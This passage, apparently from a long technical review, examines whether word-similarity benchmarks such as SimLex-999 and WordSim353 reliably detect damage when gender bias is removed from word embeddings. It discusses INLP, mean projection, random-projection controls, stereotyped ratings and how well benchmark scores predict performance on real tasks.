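INLP, which had the higher score, also disturbed the embedding more than mean projection did. Ravfogel and colleagues had listed the three nearest neighbors of 40 randomly chosen words before and after INLP, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues did the same for mean projection. INLP changed 43 of the 120 neighbors, while mean projection changed 8. For a set of given names, where some change is intended, INLP changed 56 of 66 neighbors and mean projection changed 24.

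| Word | Original neighbors | After mean projection | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *couch* | *sofa*, *sitting*, *bed* | *sofa*, *sitting*, *bed* | *sofa*, *couches*, *loveseat* |
| *initial* | *subsequent*, *prior*, *following* | *subsequent*, *prior*, *following* | *intial*, *inital*, *subsequent* |
| *seaside* | *beach*, *beachside*, *picturesque* | *beach*, *beachside*, *picturesque* | *beachside*, *idyllic*, *seafront* |
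| *robert* | *richard*, *william*, *james* | *richard*, *william*, *james* | *pattinson*, *mccammon*, *blacksportsonline* |

Ravfogel and colleagues saw minimal change to the random words in these lists and no harm, while Haghighatkhah and colleagues preferred mean projection because its neighborhoods were more stable. Some of the changes look like improvements. For example, a loveseat is more like a couch than a bed is, which is the distinction SimLex-999 rewards. Others have no obvious benefit, and none of the changes to *couch*, *initial* or *seaside* has a clear connection to gender.

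The change to *robert* had no effect on the SimLex-999 score, because that list contains no names.

### Directions that dominate the embedding

Work on improving embeddings without debiasing them suggests why removing high-variance directions helps. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the vectors in every embedding they tested share a large common part. In GloVe, the average of all the word vectors has a length of 3.15, while a typical word vector has a length of 8.30. After they subtracted this average, a few directions held much of the remaining variance.

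Their method has three steps:

1. Subtract the average vector from every word vector.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the vectors vary most.
3. Project out the top few, about one for every 100 dimensions.

Removing two directions from the GloVe vectors raised their SimLex-999 score from 0.408 to 0.450 and their WordSim353 score from 0.738 to 0.768. Removing three directions from the word2vec vectors, which were already spread more evenly, raised the same scores by less than 0.01 each. However, GloVe's score on the 65-pair RG list fell from 0.770 to 0.744.

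Removing something that all words share does not in itself improve a ranking. If every word had the same component a along a direction, projecting it out would turn each cosine c into

c' = (c − a²) / (1 − a²)

This lowers every cosine that is below 1 but keeps their order, so the Spearman correlation would not change. The gain must come from word vectors differing in how far they extend along these directions.

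Mu and Viswanath found that a word's position along the top directions depends significantly on its frequency, which can distort the ranking of word pairs by cosine. As an invented example, suppose the common but unrelated words *money* and *morning* both have a component of 0.6 along a frequency direction, and their cosine is 0.40. *Camel* also has a component of 0.6, its rarer synonym *dromedary* has one of 0.1, and their cosine is 0.38. The unrelated pair ranks higher at first. Projecting out the frequency direction lowers its cosine to 0.06 and raises the cosine of *camel* and *dromedary* to 0.40.

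A similar gain is possible without removing any information. Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2018), in *Uncovering divergent linguistic information in word embeddings*, multiplied each word vector's component along each principal direction by λ^α, where λ measures how strongly the word vectors extend along that direction. A negative α weakens the strong directions relative to the weak ones, and reversing the transformation recovers the original vectors. With α = −0.85, GloVe's SimLex-999 score rose from 0.407 to 0.515, nearly as large a gain as INLP's. The new score is somewhat optimistic because they chose the α that did best on SimLex-999 itself.

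A benchmark score depends on how much weight the cosine gives to each direction, and losing information can improve that balance. This resolves the puzzle that Ravfogel and colleagues described. A higher score does not necessarily make the vectors more useful to a system that learns its own weights. Artetxe and colleagues point out that a neural network can learn such an adjustment itself.

Gentler versions of the same idea also work. Liu, Ungar and Sedoc (2018), in *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation*, used a conceptor to shrink the high-variance directions of the whole vocabulary, which raised SimLex-999 scores by up to 19% relative to the original scores. The gains from conceptors in debiasing papers could therefore come from the same shrinking. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) weights words by frequency when centering and rescaling the vectors, which gave better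 results on sentence similarity than weighting every word equally.

### How well this explains the INLP gain

These experiments show that removing or weakening dominant directions can raise the scores without using gender information. INLP may have raised them in the same way, but this is an inference. It is consistent with the result from weighted random projections and with the new neighbors of *initial*, which include a misspelling. The misspelling is much rarer than the correct word, so a frequency component would keep the two apart. A direct test would measure how much variance each round of INLP removes, and whether rounds 8 to 14 remove more of the dominant directions than the other rounds do.

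There is also evidence that a gender direction estimated from word pairs partly reflects how common the words are. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained GloVe on a large collection of text, then retrained it after adding copies of sentences containing *boy*. The difference vector between *boy* and *girl* changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for *man* and *woman*, and its direction moved relative to the other gender differences. To address this, Wang and colleagues projected out one dominant direction before hard debiasing, which made male- and female-leaning words harder to separate into clusters.

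This overlap makes it hard to divide a gain neatly into a gender part and a frequency part. It could also explain why mean projection added something to the random projections, because a direction estimated from gendered words may remove a little frequency information along with gender.

### A control for every debiased embedding

Researchers can check whether a change in score is specific to gender by comparing the debiased embedding with versions of the original that lack the same number of randomly chosen directions.

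1. Count the directions that the debiasing method removed. For a projection matrix P, this is the rank of I − P, where I is the identity matrix. The number of rounds is not a safe substitute, as the three-class INLP example shows.
2. Draw the same number of random directions, weighted by the variance of the original vectors, and make them perpendicular so that each one removes a new dimension.
3. Project the original vectors along these directions. If the debiasing method left some words alone, leave the same words alone here.
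4. Compute the benchmark scores, and repeat the draw several hundred times.
5. Report where the debiased score falls among the random ones, along with the share of the total variance that each version removed.

If the debiased score is within the range of scores produced by removing random directions, there is no reason to attribute a rise or fall to the removal of gender. If it is outside that range, removing the chosen directions had an effect that removing random ones does not. Even then, gender is only one possible reason, because the chosen directions may also contain frequency or other information. A large difference between the variance removed with the chosen directions and with the random ones would also suggest that the comparison is uneven.

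Comparison with random projections has also changed the interpretation of experiments on language models. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) removed grammatical information from BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. INLP used 779 projections to remove information about syntactic dependencies, which cut accuracy from 94% to 9%. The same number of random projections cut it to 5%, so the INLP result is not evidence that BERT relied on the grammatical information. Mean projection needed only 41 directions and reduced accuracy to 79%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94%, which supports the claim that the information mattered.

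Random projections are not a suitable control for methods that retrain the embedding or pass it through an encoder. The closest equivalent for these methods is to run the same procedure without its gender objective, as Kaneko and Bollegala did with their encoder.

A rise needs as much explanation as a fall, partly because it can hide damage. If removing dominant directions adds 0.07 to a score and losing useful information subtracts 0.05, the score still rises by 0.02. Researchers can reduce this problem by applying Mu and Viswanath's method first and then debiasing the result. The "before" score then already includes most of the gain from removing dominant directions, so a loss of useful information is more likely to show up as a drop.

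## Gendered word pairs and stereotypes in the human ratings

Most benchmark pairs don't involve gender, so debiasing can badly distort gendered words with little effect on the total score. Some of the gendered pairs reflect stereotypes, and an embedding can score higher by reproducing them. Kaneko and Bollegala added opposite-gender versions of the gendered pairs, but this hardly changed the ranking of debiasing methods. Scoring the gendered pairs separately is more informative, although there are too few for a precise score.

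### How few pairs involve gender

Haghighatkhah and colleagues counted only 62 pairs in SimLex-999 (6.2%) that contain an explicitly gendered word. These words are all nouns, so the 333 verb and adjective pairs don't measure any damage that debiasing does to them.

Debiasing could badly damage the 62 pairs while lowering the total score only slightly. If it left their cosines unrelated to the human ratings, and the pairs were otherwise typical of the list, GloVe's score would fall from 0.373 to roughly 0.373 × 937/999 = 0.350. Steiger's test could barely detect that drop and would probably miss milder damage. A gain like INLP's 0.116, five times as large as the drop, would hide the loss.

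### Stereotyped and one-sided ratings

Kaneko and Bollegala point out that these benchmarks were not designed with gender bias in mind. In the MEN benchmark, *sexy* has higher ratings with *lady* and *girl* than with *man* and *guy*. A debiased embedding that places *sexy* equally close to all four words therefore scores lower on these pairs than an embedding that reproduces the stereotype.

Benchmarks can also include a word pair for one gender but not the other. Kaneko and Bollegala note that several lists pair *soldier* with masculine words, but none pairs it with a feminine word. SimLex-999 has similar gaps. Hill and colleagues' data file pairs *man* with *warrior*, *sentry* and *victor*, and *boy* with *soldier*, while it pairs *woman* with *secretary* and *girl* with *maid*. None of these pairs has an opposite-gender version in the list. The rating of 4.72 for *man*–*warrior* might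 reflect a stereotype, but readers can't tell without a rating for *woman*–*warrior*.

One-sided coverage does not always reward bias. Raters gave *woman*–*secretary* only 1.98 out of 10, so an embedding that places the two words close together scores lower on SimLex-999. Relatedness benchmarks are probably more prone to rewarding bias, because a stereotype is an association. A rater who thinks of secretaries as women can reasonably call the two words related without thinking they mean similar things.

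### Gender-balanced benchmarks

To balance the lists, Kaneko and Bollegala added opposite-gender versions of existing pairs with the same ratings. For example, if a list contained *baby*–*mother*, they added *baby*–*father*. This increased WordSim353 from 353 to 366 pairs, MTurk-771 from 771 to 784 and SimLex-999 from 999 to 1,043.

They then scored each set of vectors on the original and balanced lists. The table gives Spearman correlations multiplied by 100, with the original list first.

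| Vectors | WordSim353 | MTurk-771 | SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 61.6, 62.9 | 64.9, 63.9 | 34.7, 35.9 |
| GloVe after hard debiasing | 61.7, 63.1 | 65.1, 64.1 | 35.0, 36.1 |
| GloVe after gender-preserving debiasing | 59.7, 61.0 | 63.9, 63.1 | 33.9, 35.0 |
| GN-GloVe | 62.5, 63.7 | 66.2, 65.5 | 37.0, 38.1 |
| GN-GloVe after gender-preserving debiasing | 63.2, 64.3 | 67.9, 67.4 | 38.4, 39.5 |

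These five sets of vectors rank in the same order on every list, balanced or not. Balancing moved all the scores in a column in the same direction by similar amounts, and it changed the gap between each method's score and GloVe's by at most 0.5 points.

If stereotypes had accounted for much of GloVe's original score, balancing should have lowered that score more than it lowered the scores of the debiased vectors. On MTurk-771, GloVe did lose slightly more than the two GN-GloVe versions (1.0 point against 0.7 and 0.5), but the hard-debiased version also lost 1.0. On WordSim353, GloVe gained slightly more than either GN-GloVe version. Even on MEN, where balancing added 122 pairs, GloVe lost 0.4 points and its hard-debiased version lost 0.3.

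Stereotypes may still affect the ratings, because the new pairs make up only 1.7% to 4.2% of the three balanced lists in the table and the original stereotyped pairs are still there. The total for a balanced list therefore has much the same weakness as the total for the original. Later work has continued to use the standard lists. For instance, the 2020 debiasing paper *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* measures semantic loss on benchmarks including MEN and SimLex-999.

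### Are the copied ratings right?

Copying a rating assumes that people would judge both versions of a pair alike. SimLex-999 contains two pairs along with their opposite-gender versions, which allows a small check. Raters gave *woman*–*wife* 5.72 and *man*–*husband* 5.32, and *child*–*boy* 5.75 and *girl*–*child* 5.38. Individual raters disagreed enough that differences of about 0.4 could easily be due to chance. The assumption looks reasonable for these pairs, but none of them involves an occupation or another obvious stereotype.

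The assumption fails if both words are gendered and only one changes. *Prince*–*king* has a rating of 5.92, but *king*–*princess* has only 3.27, because the second pair differs in gender as well as rank. The proper counterpart of *prince*–*king* is *princess*–*queen*. Kaneko and Bollegala's example has only one gendered word, and they do not explain how they handled pairs with two.

They acknowledge that new ratings would be better, but say they would be costly to collect and inconsistent with the original ratings. The cost need not be high, because fifty people could each rate all the gendered pairs in one session. SimLex-999 has 62 such pairs and Kaneko and Bollegala added 44, making 106, which is fewer than the 119 pairs that each original rater judged. Rating the old and new pairs together would also avoid inconsistency within the gendered set.

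Researchers have rerated entire benchmarks before. Kliegr and Zamazal (2018) collected new ratings for the WordSim353 pairs. Their data page, *Measuring semantic similarity by Word INterchangeability*, has one version that uses the original instructions and another in which raters judged how interchangeable the words are.

New ratings would still not settle what an unbiased embedding should do. If people rated *woman*–*secretary* higher than *man*–*secretary*, accurate new ratings would put the stereotype back into the benchmark. Copying one pair's rating to the other would keep the stereotype out, but the benchmark would then reflect a judgment about how the words ought to compare instead of what people think. Researchers need to decide which of these to measure.

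Raters of word pairs could judge separately how similar two words are and whether the connection between them depends on a stereotype. *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embedding with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* used a similar approach in its human test, in which 18 people judged whether each analogy was biased and, separately, whether it made sense.

An average rating can also hide disagreement about stereotypes. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026), nine people at a French university guessed people's gender from facts such as their occupation. Five relied on stereotypes, and four preferred neutral answers. The sample was very small, and guessing gender is a different task from rating similarity, but the result is a reason to publish individual ratings as well as averages.

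### When gender is part of the meaning

Some gender differences in the ratings reflect what words mean rather than a bias to remove. *It's All in the Name* (2019), a paper on debiasing with first names, tests whether appropriate gender analogies survive. *Woman* is to *grandmother* as *man* is to *grandfather* by definition, but pairing *woman* with *housewife* and *man* with *shopkeeper* reflects a stereotype.

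SimLex-999 contains several pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, and their ratings vary widely:

| Pair | Rating out of 10 |
|---|---|
| *wife*–*husband* | 2.30 |
| *groom*–*bride* | 3.17 |
| *woman*–*man* | 3.33 |
| *lady*–*gentleman* | 3.42 |
| *uncle*–*aunt* | 5.50 |
| *actress*–*actor* | 7.12 |
| *heroine*–*hero* | 8.78 |

Raters seem to have treated gender as central to the meanings of *wife* and *husband* but minor to the meaning of *hero*. Methods that remove gender from every word, such as INLP and mean projection, can erase this distinction. For example, if *wife* and *husband* have a cosine of 0.70 and gender components of −0.30 and 0.30, projecting out the gender direction raises the cosine to 0.87, although people rated the two words as very dissimilar.

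The same change could help on WordSim353, because its instructions treat opposites as similar.

### Scoring gendered pairs separately

Researchers can report separate scores for the gendered pairs and the rest, before and after debiasing. This needs no new ratings, and in SimLex-999 it shows changes in the 62 gendered pairs that the other 937 could mask in a combined score.

The score for the gendered pairs will be imprecise because there are only 62 of them. By the formula for a Spearman correlation, a score of 0.373 on these pairs has a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.58, while the same score on the other 937 pairs would have an interval of 0.31 to 0.43. Smaller sets are almost useless. Balancing added only 13 pairs to WordSim353, and a score of 0.70 on that many pairs would have an interval of 0.17 to 0.92.

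Comparing scores before and after debiasing on the same pairs helps, but not enough to detect small changes. With 62 pairs, the smallest significant change would be about 0.05 if the old and new cosines had a correlation of 0.98, and about 0.11 if the correlation were 0.90. The lower correlation may be more realistic because debiasing is most likely to move these words.

The true uncertainty is even larger because the pairs share words: 23 of them contain *man*, *boy* or *wife*. Nine pairs join *wife*, *woman*, *boy* or *princess* to an unrelated word, as in *wife*–*straw* and *rice*–*boy*. Almost any usable embedding will rank these near the bottom, which raises the score for the gendered pairs without testing how the embedding represents gender.

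With so few pairs, it is practical to publish every cosine before and after debiasing, grouped by the change that the researcher wants:

| Group | Examples | Intended effect of debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Gender belongs to the meaning | *woman*–*wife*, *boy*–*son*, *wife*–*husband* | Little change |
| The connection may be a stereotype | *woman*–*secretary*, *man*–*warrior* | A cosine closer to that of the opposite-gender version |
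| The words are unrelated | *wife*–*straw*, *rice*–*boy* | Little change |

Several people should sort the pairs before anyone computes the scores, since some pairs, such as *girl*–*maid*, could go in either of the first two groups. Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten crowd workers judge each occupation word for stereotypes, and a similar vote would work here. For each pair that may reflect a stereotype, the researcher can compute the cosine of the opposite-gender version, even though that version has no human rating.

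Zhao and colleagues created SemBias to test whether an embedding separates definitional gender from stereotype. Each question has one pair that differs in gender by definition (*waiter*–*waitress*), one stereotyped pair (*doctor*–*nurse*) and two pairs with no gender relation, such as *dog*–*cat*. The embedding's answer is the pair whose difference vector is most closely aligned with *he* minus *she*. For a well-debiased embedding, this should be the definitional pair.

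Kaneko and Bollegala gave this test to the GloVe vectors in the earlier table. Over all 440 questions, hard debiasing raised the share of definitional answers from 80.2% to 84.1%. But on the 40 questions whose definitional pairs were not among the training examples, that share fell from 57.5% to 25%, and the share of stereotyped answers rose from 20% to 47.5%. This failure was not visible in the same vectors' similarity scores, which had changed by no more than 0.3 points on the three original benchmarks. The size of the failure is uncertain because the 40 questions use only two definitional pairs.

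*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) argues that SemBias favors methods such as hard debiasing, which work directly on the difference between *he* and *she*. More generally, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) found in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* that bias measures based on gendered word pairs are not robust. Results for a few gendered pairs should also be treated with caution.

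### Race and other attributes

Kaneko and Bollegala planned to extend their debiasing method to ethnicity, age and religion, but their way of balancing benchmarks would be harder to extend. Many gendered words have one obvious counterpart, such as *father* for *mother*, but race and religion involve more than two groups, and few words have exact equivalents across them. A researcher would have to decide which groups to include and whether the same rating makes sense for all of them.

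The benchmarks contain much less material on race, ethnicity and nationality than on gender. SimLex-999 has no words for racial, ethnic or national groups, so a method that removed racial information could ruin the vectors for all such words without directly affecting any pair. WordSim353 includes some names, but it pairs *Arafat* with both *peace* and *terror*, and the ratings of those pairs probably depend on the raters' politics and the news at the time. For attributes like these, researchers need to choose new word pairs and collect ratings for them.

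## How well similarity scores predict usefulness

Similarity scores are only loosely linked to how useful an embedding is. Embeddings with higher scores tend to do better at some tasks, such as judging whether a review is favorable, but not at others, such as labeling parts of speech. Comparing one embedding before and after debiasing is a less demanding use of a benchmark than ranking unrelated embeddings, so a large drop in score is a good reason to suspect damage. A steady score is weaker evidence that the embedding is undamaged, because the word pairs cover few words and few kinds of relation.

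### Objections to similarity tests

Faruqui and colleagues concluded in 2016 that word-similarity tasks are not appropriate for evaluating word vectors. One of their objections is that even when a benchmark separates similarity from relatedness, it is unclear which one an embedding ought to capture, since the answer can depend on the task. A system that labels parts of speech can usefully treat *cat* and *man* as alike, since both are nouns, but vectors trained for that purpose would lose points on a similarity benchmark.

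The benchmarks also treat each word as having one sense. WordSim353 rates *bank*–*money* 8.5 out of 10, so an embedding loses points if its vector for *bank* also reflects riverbanks. *Just Rank* (Wang, Kuo and Li, 2022) adds the example of *stock*, which is rated 6.34 with *oil* but only 1.81 with *egg*, apparently because the raters had the stock market in mind and not a supermarket's stock.

Another objection is that researchers can tune an embedding on the same pairs they use to test it. Most machine-learning datasets have separate parts for training, tuning and testing, but similarity benchmarks do not. They are hard to split because they are small. The ten lists that Faruqui and colleagues examined average 781 pairs. One workaround is to tune on one list and test on the others. The same risk arises in debiasing if a researcher uses the SimLex-999 score to choose how many directions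 to remove and then reports that score.

Cosine similarity also reflects how common words are. In *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015) trained linear classifiers to tell frequent words from rare ones from their vectors alone. With GloVe, the classifiers were almost always right when the cutoff was 1,000 occurrences or fewer. In another embedding, the closest neighbors of the words in WordSim353 tended to be more common than more distant neighbors.

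Some of these objections matter more than others when comparing scores before and after debiasing. Debiasing doesn't change the ratings or the senses the raters had in mind, so those flaws affect both scores. Word frequency is a more serious problem, because a debiasing method may remove frequency information along with gender information and so raise the score.

The remaining objection is that similarity scores correlate weakly with performance on real tasks. Faruqui and colleagues cite two 2015 studies for this, one by Schnabel and colleagues and the other by Tsvetkov, Faruqui and colleagues. Tsvetkov's group reports that the correlation is often poor and proposes comparing vectors with features from hand-built dictionaries instead.

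### Scores and task performance

Schnabel and colleagues compared six 50-dimensional embeddings on finding noun phrases in sentences (chunking) and on classifying movie reviews as positive or negative. Task results are F1 scores, which combine the share of the system's answers that were correct with the share of true cases it found. All numbers are multiplied by 100.

| Embedding | WordSim353 | Chunking | Movie reviews |
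|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW (a version of word2vec) | 64.0 | 93.93 | 75.78 |
| GloVe | 54.8 | 93.93 | 74.87 |
| TSCCA | 54.4 | 94.09 | 75.02 |
| Collobert and Weston | 49.8 | 94.12 | 72.37 |
| Hellinger PCA | 32.9 | 93.96 | 69.45 |
| Random projections | 19.5 | 93.90 | 62.95 |

The WordSim353 scores rank the embeddings in almost the same order as the movie review results (a Spearman correlation of 0.94), but they have almost no correlation with the chunking results (0.06). Both correlations are very rough because they cover only six embeddings. The low chunking correlation also counts less against WordSim353 than it seems to, because the chunker scored 93.78 with no embedding at all and so is a poor test of the vectors' quality.

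Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, found a stronger conflict between similarity scores and usefulness. They trained nine versions of word2vec that differed only in window size, the number of words on each side that count as context. They kept the vectors fixed and used them for chunking, finding names and labeling parts of speech.

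| Benchmark | Score, window of 1 | Score, window of 30 | Correlation with chunking | With finding names | With parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim353 | 0.621 | 0.698 | −0.90 | −0.75 | −0.88 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.589 | 0.593 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.344 | 0.271 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Chiu and colleagues call SimLex-999 a good predictor of task performance and suggest this is because it separates similarity from relatedness. A wide context window captures a word's topic, which helps with relatedness, while a narrow one captures its grammatical role, which helps with all three tasks.

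But the nine versions differ only in window size, and any two quantities that fall steadily as the window widens will have a correlation near 1, whatever the reason. The perfect correlation between SimLex-999 and chunking therefore shows only that both scores are higher with narrow windows. It does not show that SimLex-999 would detect damage from debiasing. The MTurk-771 scores varied by only 0.017 across all nine versions, so sampling error could account for much of their order.

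The main reply to the critics is *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance* (Rogers, Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky, 2018). Rogers and colleagues tested 60 embeddings on eight tasks, including the three that Chiu and colleagues had used. Similarity scores had a low correlation with performance on those three but correlated with performance on the other five: classifying the relation between two nouns, separating opinion from fact, judging sentiment in sentences and in longer reviews, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They conclude that the traditional tests are useful for predicting performance on some tasks. Their embeddings ranged from 25 to 500 dimensions, which may explain part of the correlation if larger vectors do better on both kinds of test.

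*Just Rank* is often more negative in its wording than in its numbers. Wang, Kuo and Li tested 67 sentence embeddings and 38 word embeddings, and compared the word embeddings on ten tasks. A simple classifier received the combined vectors of the words in each text. These are the correlations between benchmark scores and results for six of the tasks, with the average over all ten:

| Task | WordSim353 | MTurk-771 | SimLex-999 |
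|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a scientific citation | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of movie reviews | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Opinion or fact | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Type of question | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average of all ten | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

All three benchmarks correlate positively with every task, and MTurk-771 correlates fairly strongly with about half of them. The estimates in the table are too imprecise to establish that MTurk-771 is a better predictor than SimLex-999. Even if the 38 embeddings were independent, a correlation of 0.44 would have a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 0.67.

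### Comparing an embedding with its earlier version

Embeddings from different sources can differ in their training text, window, algorithm and number of dimensions, all of which can affect a task in ways that a list of word pairs cannot detect. Most of these stay fixed when a researcher projects a few directions out of existing vectors. The benchmark then only has to detect a loss of information, which is easier than predicting which of two unrelated embeddings will work better. Low correlations between similarity scores and task performance across dozens of embeddings therefore don't directly measure how well the benchmark detects that loss.

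The closest available test, also in *Just Rank*, suggests that similarity scores don't reliably predict whether changing an embedding will make it more useful. The paper's 38 word embeddings include 19 originals and a copy of each modified with All-but-the-Top, Mu and Viswanath's method of subtracting the average vector and removing dominant directions, so each can be compared before and after. The method raised the score on each of the three benchmarks for 79% of the embeddings. Results mostly got worse on five of the ten tasks, mostly improved on four and split evenly on one. For example, 95% of the embeddings did worse at classifying short phrases as positive or negative, while 85% did better at deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

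Wang, Kuo and Li report only how many embeddings improved, so some of these changes may be tiny. They offer an explanation based on sentence embeddings, where similar methods mainly improved the ranking of less similar pairs. Most tasks depend more on whether the most similar items are close together. The classifiers could also learn their own weights for each dimension, so a rebalanced cosine would help them less.

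Benchmark scores also did not track task performance in a test of debiased embeddings. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang and colleagues trained a system on several sets of vectors to work out which phrases in a text refer to the same person or thing, a task called coreference resolution. On ordinary text, the system had an F1 score of 66.5% with the original GloVe vectors. It scored 66.1% both with GN-GloVe, which has higher scores than GloVe on all three benchmarks, and with gender-preserving debiasing, which lowers all three. Double-Hard Debias lowered the F1 score by 0.1 points. The paper reports no significance tests for these differences, so the safest reading is that none of the methods hurt performance on this task much.

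The benchmarks also leave most of the vocabulary untested. Together, the three contain 2,123 pairs, so they have at most 4,246 different words. The GloVe vectors in that experiment covered 322,636 words, so at least 98.7% of them appear in no pair. A projection affects every word, and a sample of this size should reveal damage that is spread evenly, but it might miss damage confined to medical terms, place names or verb endings.

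SimLex-999 and MTurk-771 don't test relations between different parts of speech, because SimLex-999 never pairs them and MTurk-771 contains only nouns. If debiasing moved nouns closer to verbs but preserved the order of similarities within each group, neither score would change. Tagging tasks seem to need this information about parts of speech. In the experiments by Rogers and colleagues, results on those tasks correlated highly with how often a word's neighbors shared its part of speech or grammatical form.

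### Analogies

To complete "a is to b as c is to d", researchers usually pick the word d whose vector is closest to c − a + b. If all the vectors have length 1, this is the same as choosing the d with the highest value of

cos(d, c) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, b)

Analogy tests therefore depend on cosines, just as similarity scores do, and Rogers and colleagues found a high correlation between the two kinds of test. But analogy tests cover more. The most common set has 8,869 questions about meaning, such as countries and their capitals, and 10,675 about grammar, such as plurals and verb tenses.

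Some of the questions are about gender, so the total score is hard to use for judging debiasing. *Sparse PPMI Graph Averaging for Random Indexing Embeddings* (August 2026), which also evaluates new static vectors on SimLex-999 and WordSim353, reports 506 questions in the set's family section. These have the form "*boy* is to *girl* as *brother* is to *sister*". A method that removes gender from every word should fail many of them.

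This may have happened in *Double-Hard Debias*. Ordinary hard debiasing, which leaves gendered words unchanged, lowered accuracy on questions about meaning from 80.5% to 80.3%. A stronger version that projected every word lowered it to 78.6%. That 1.9-point drop is about 170 questions, so the family section could account for all of it, but Wang and colleagues do not break the result down by section. Reporting the family questions separately would show whether a method lost anything besides gender.

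### Sorting words into categories

Concept categorization tests groups of words instead of pairs. Software sorts the vectors into clusters, and a good embedding puts *sandwich* with *hotdog* and *dog* with *cat*. The score, called purity, is the share of words that belong to the most common category in their cluster. Wang and colleagues used four lists:

| Vectors | AP | ESSLLI | Battig | BLESS |
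|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 55.6 | 72.7 | 51.2 | 81.0 |
| After hard debiasing | 62.3 | 79.5 | 50.0 | 84.5 |
| After gender-preserving debiasing | 56.1 | 75.0 | 49.0 | 78.5 |
| After Double-Hard Debias | 59.6 | 72.7 | 46.7 | 79.5 |

They conclude that their method caused no significant degradation, but they do not report a statistical test, and purity on the Battig list fell by 4.5 points. The same method raised purity by 0.2 points with word2vec vectors, so the fall may be specific to GloVe or just noise. Purity can be very unstable. The ESSLLI percentages are consistent with a list of 44 words, in which each word accounts for 2.3 points, and the clustering algorithm usually starts from random positions. A researcher should repeat the clustering many times before and after debiasing and compare the averages.

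Categorization tests can reveal damage that word-pair benchmarks miss. If a debiasing projection moved animal and food words closer together, *dog* and *cat* could keep the same cosine similarity even though the two groups could no longer be separated.

### Nearest neighbors

Neighbor overlap needs no ratings, so it can cover the whole vocabulary. For a word w, let N(w) be its k nearest neighbors before debiasing and N′(w) its k nearest neighbors afterward. The overlap is

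|N(w) ∩ N′(w)| / k

Overlap shows where an embedding changed, but not whether the change was harmful. Some of the new neighbors after INLP looked like improvements. For methods that retrain the embedding, overlap also needs to be compared with a baseline, because two training runs of the same model can produce quite different neighbors, as Rogers and colleagues note.

The evidence that lost neighbors mean worse performance is mixed. *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation* (2026) found that neighborhood changes after cutting dimensions from sentence embeddings were linked to search performance on only one of two benchmarks. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) found a much stronger link, with a correlation of up to 0.97 between neighbor overlap and task performance. But it measured overlap between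 the neighbors of questions and the neighbors of their answers within one model, so the result does not apply to overlap before and after a change.

Researchers can use human judges or dictionaries to assess what kind of neighbors words have in an embedding. Schnabel and colleagues asked people to spot the intruder among a word, its two nearest neighbors and an unrelated word, such as *put* among *finally*, *eventually* and *immediately*. The easier the intruder is to spot, the more coherent the neighborhood. Rogers and colleagues used dictionaries to label the neighbors of 908 words as synonyms, opposites, misspellings and other types. Labeling neighbors this way before and after debiasing would show which types a method removes.

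EvalRank, a test that Wang, Kuo and Li propose, takes the quarter of pairs with the highest human ratings from 13 similarity lists and checks how often one word of a pair is among the other's three nearest neighbors, out of about 22,000 words. Its average correlation with the ten tasks was 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.50 for the three benchmarks. Its advantage for evaluating debiasing is that words that appear in no rated pair can also affect the result. For example, if an unrelated word moves too close to *coast*, it can push *shore* out of the top three.

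Researchers can also compare the cosines of all word pairs in a sample. *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings* (2026) computes the 19,900 cosines among 200 frequent items and measures the agreement between two embeddings by the Spearman correlation of their cosines. Comparing an embedding before and after debiasing in this way extends the correlation between old and new cosines to pairs outside the benchmarks.

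### Models that use context

The benchmarks present word pairs without sentences, but a contextual model's vector for a word such as *bank* depends on the sentence it appears in. Researchers must therefore choose how to compute a score from the many possible vectors, and different methods give different results.

*Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) averages BERT's vectors for a word over many sentences, using the model's last four layers. *Multi-Sense Embeddings for Language Models and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) instead keeps a word's senses separate. It collects up to 8,000 vectors per word, groups them into five clusters and scores a pair of words by their two closest clusters, so *bank* can match *money* through its financial sense alone.

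Researchers can also give the model the word by itself or in a short prompt. In *One Word Is Not Enough*, Ranjan (2025) tested seven current text-embedding models, which companies use mainly for search. In this table, the prompt is "Represent the semantic concept:" followed by the word.

| Model | SimLex-999, word alone | SimLex-999, with prompt | WordSim353, word alone | WordSim353, with prompt |
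|---|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3 | −0.071 | 0.587 | −0.078 | 0.715 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.566 | 0.654 | 0.723 | 0.811 |
| embed-english-v3.0 | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.715 | 0.649 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.744 | 0.651 |

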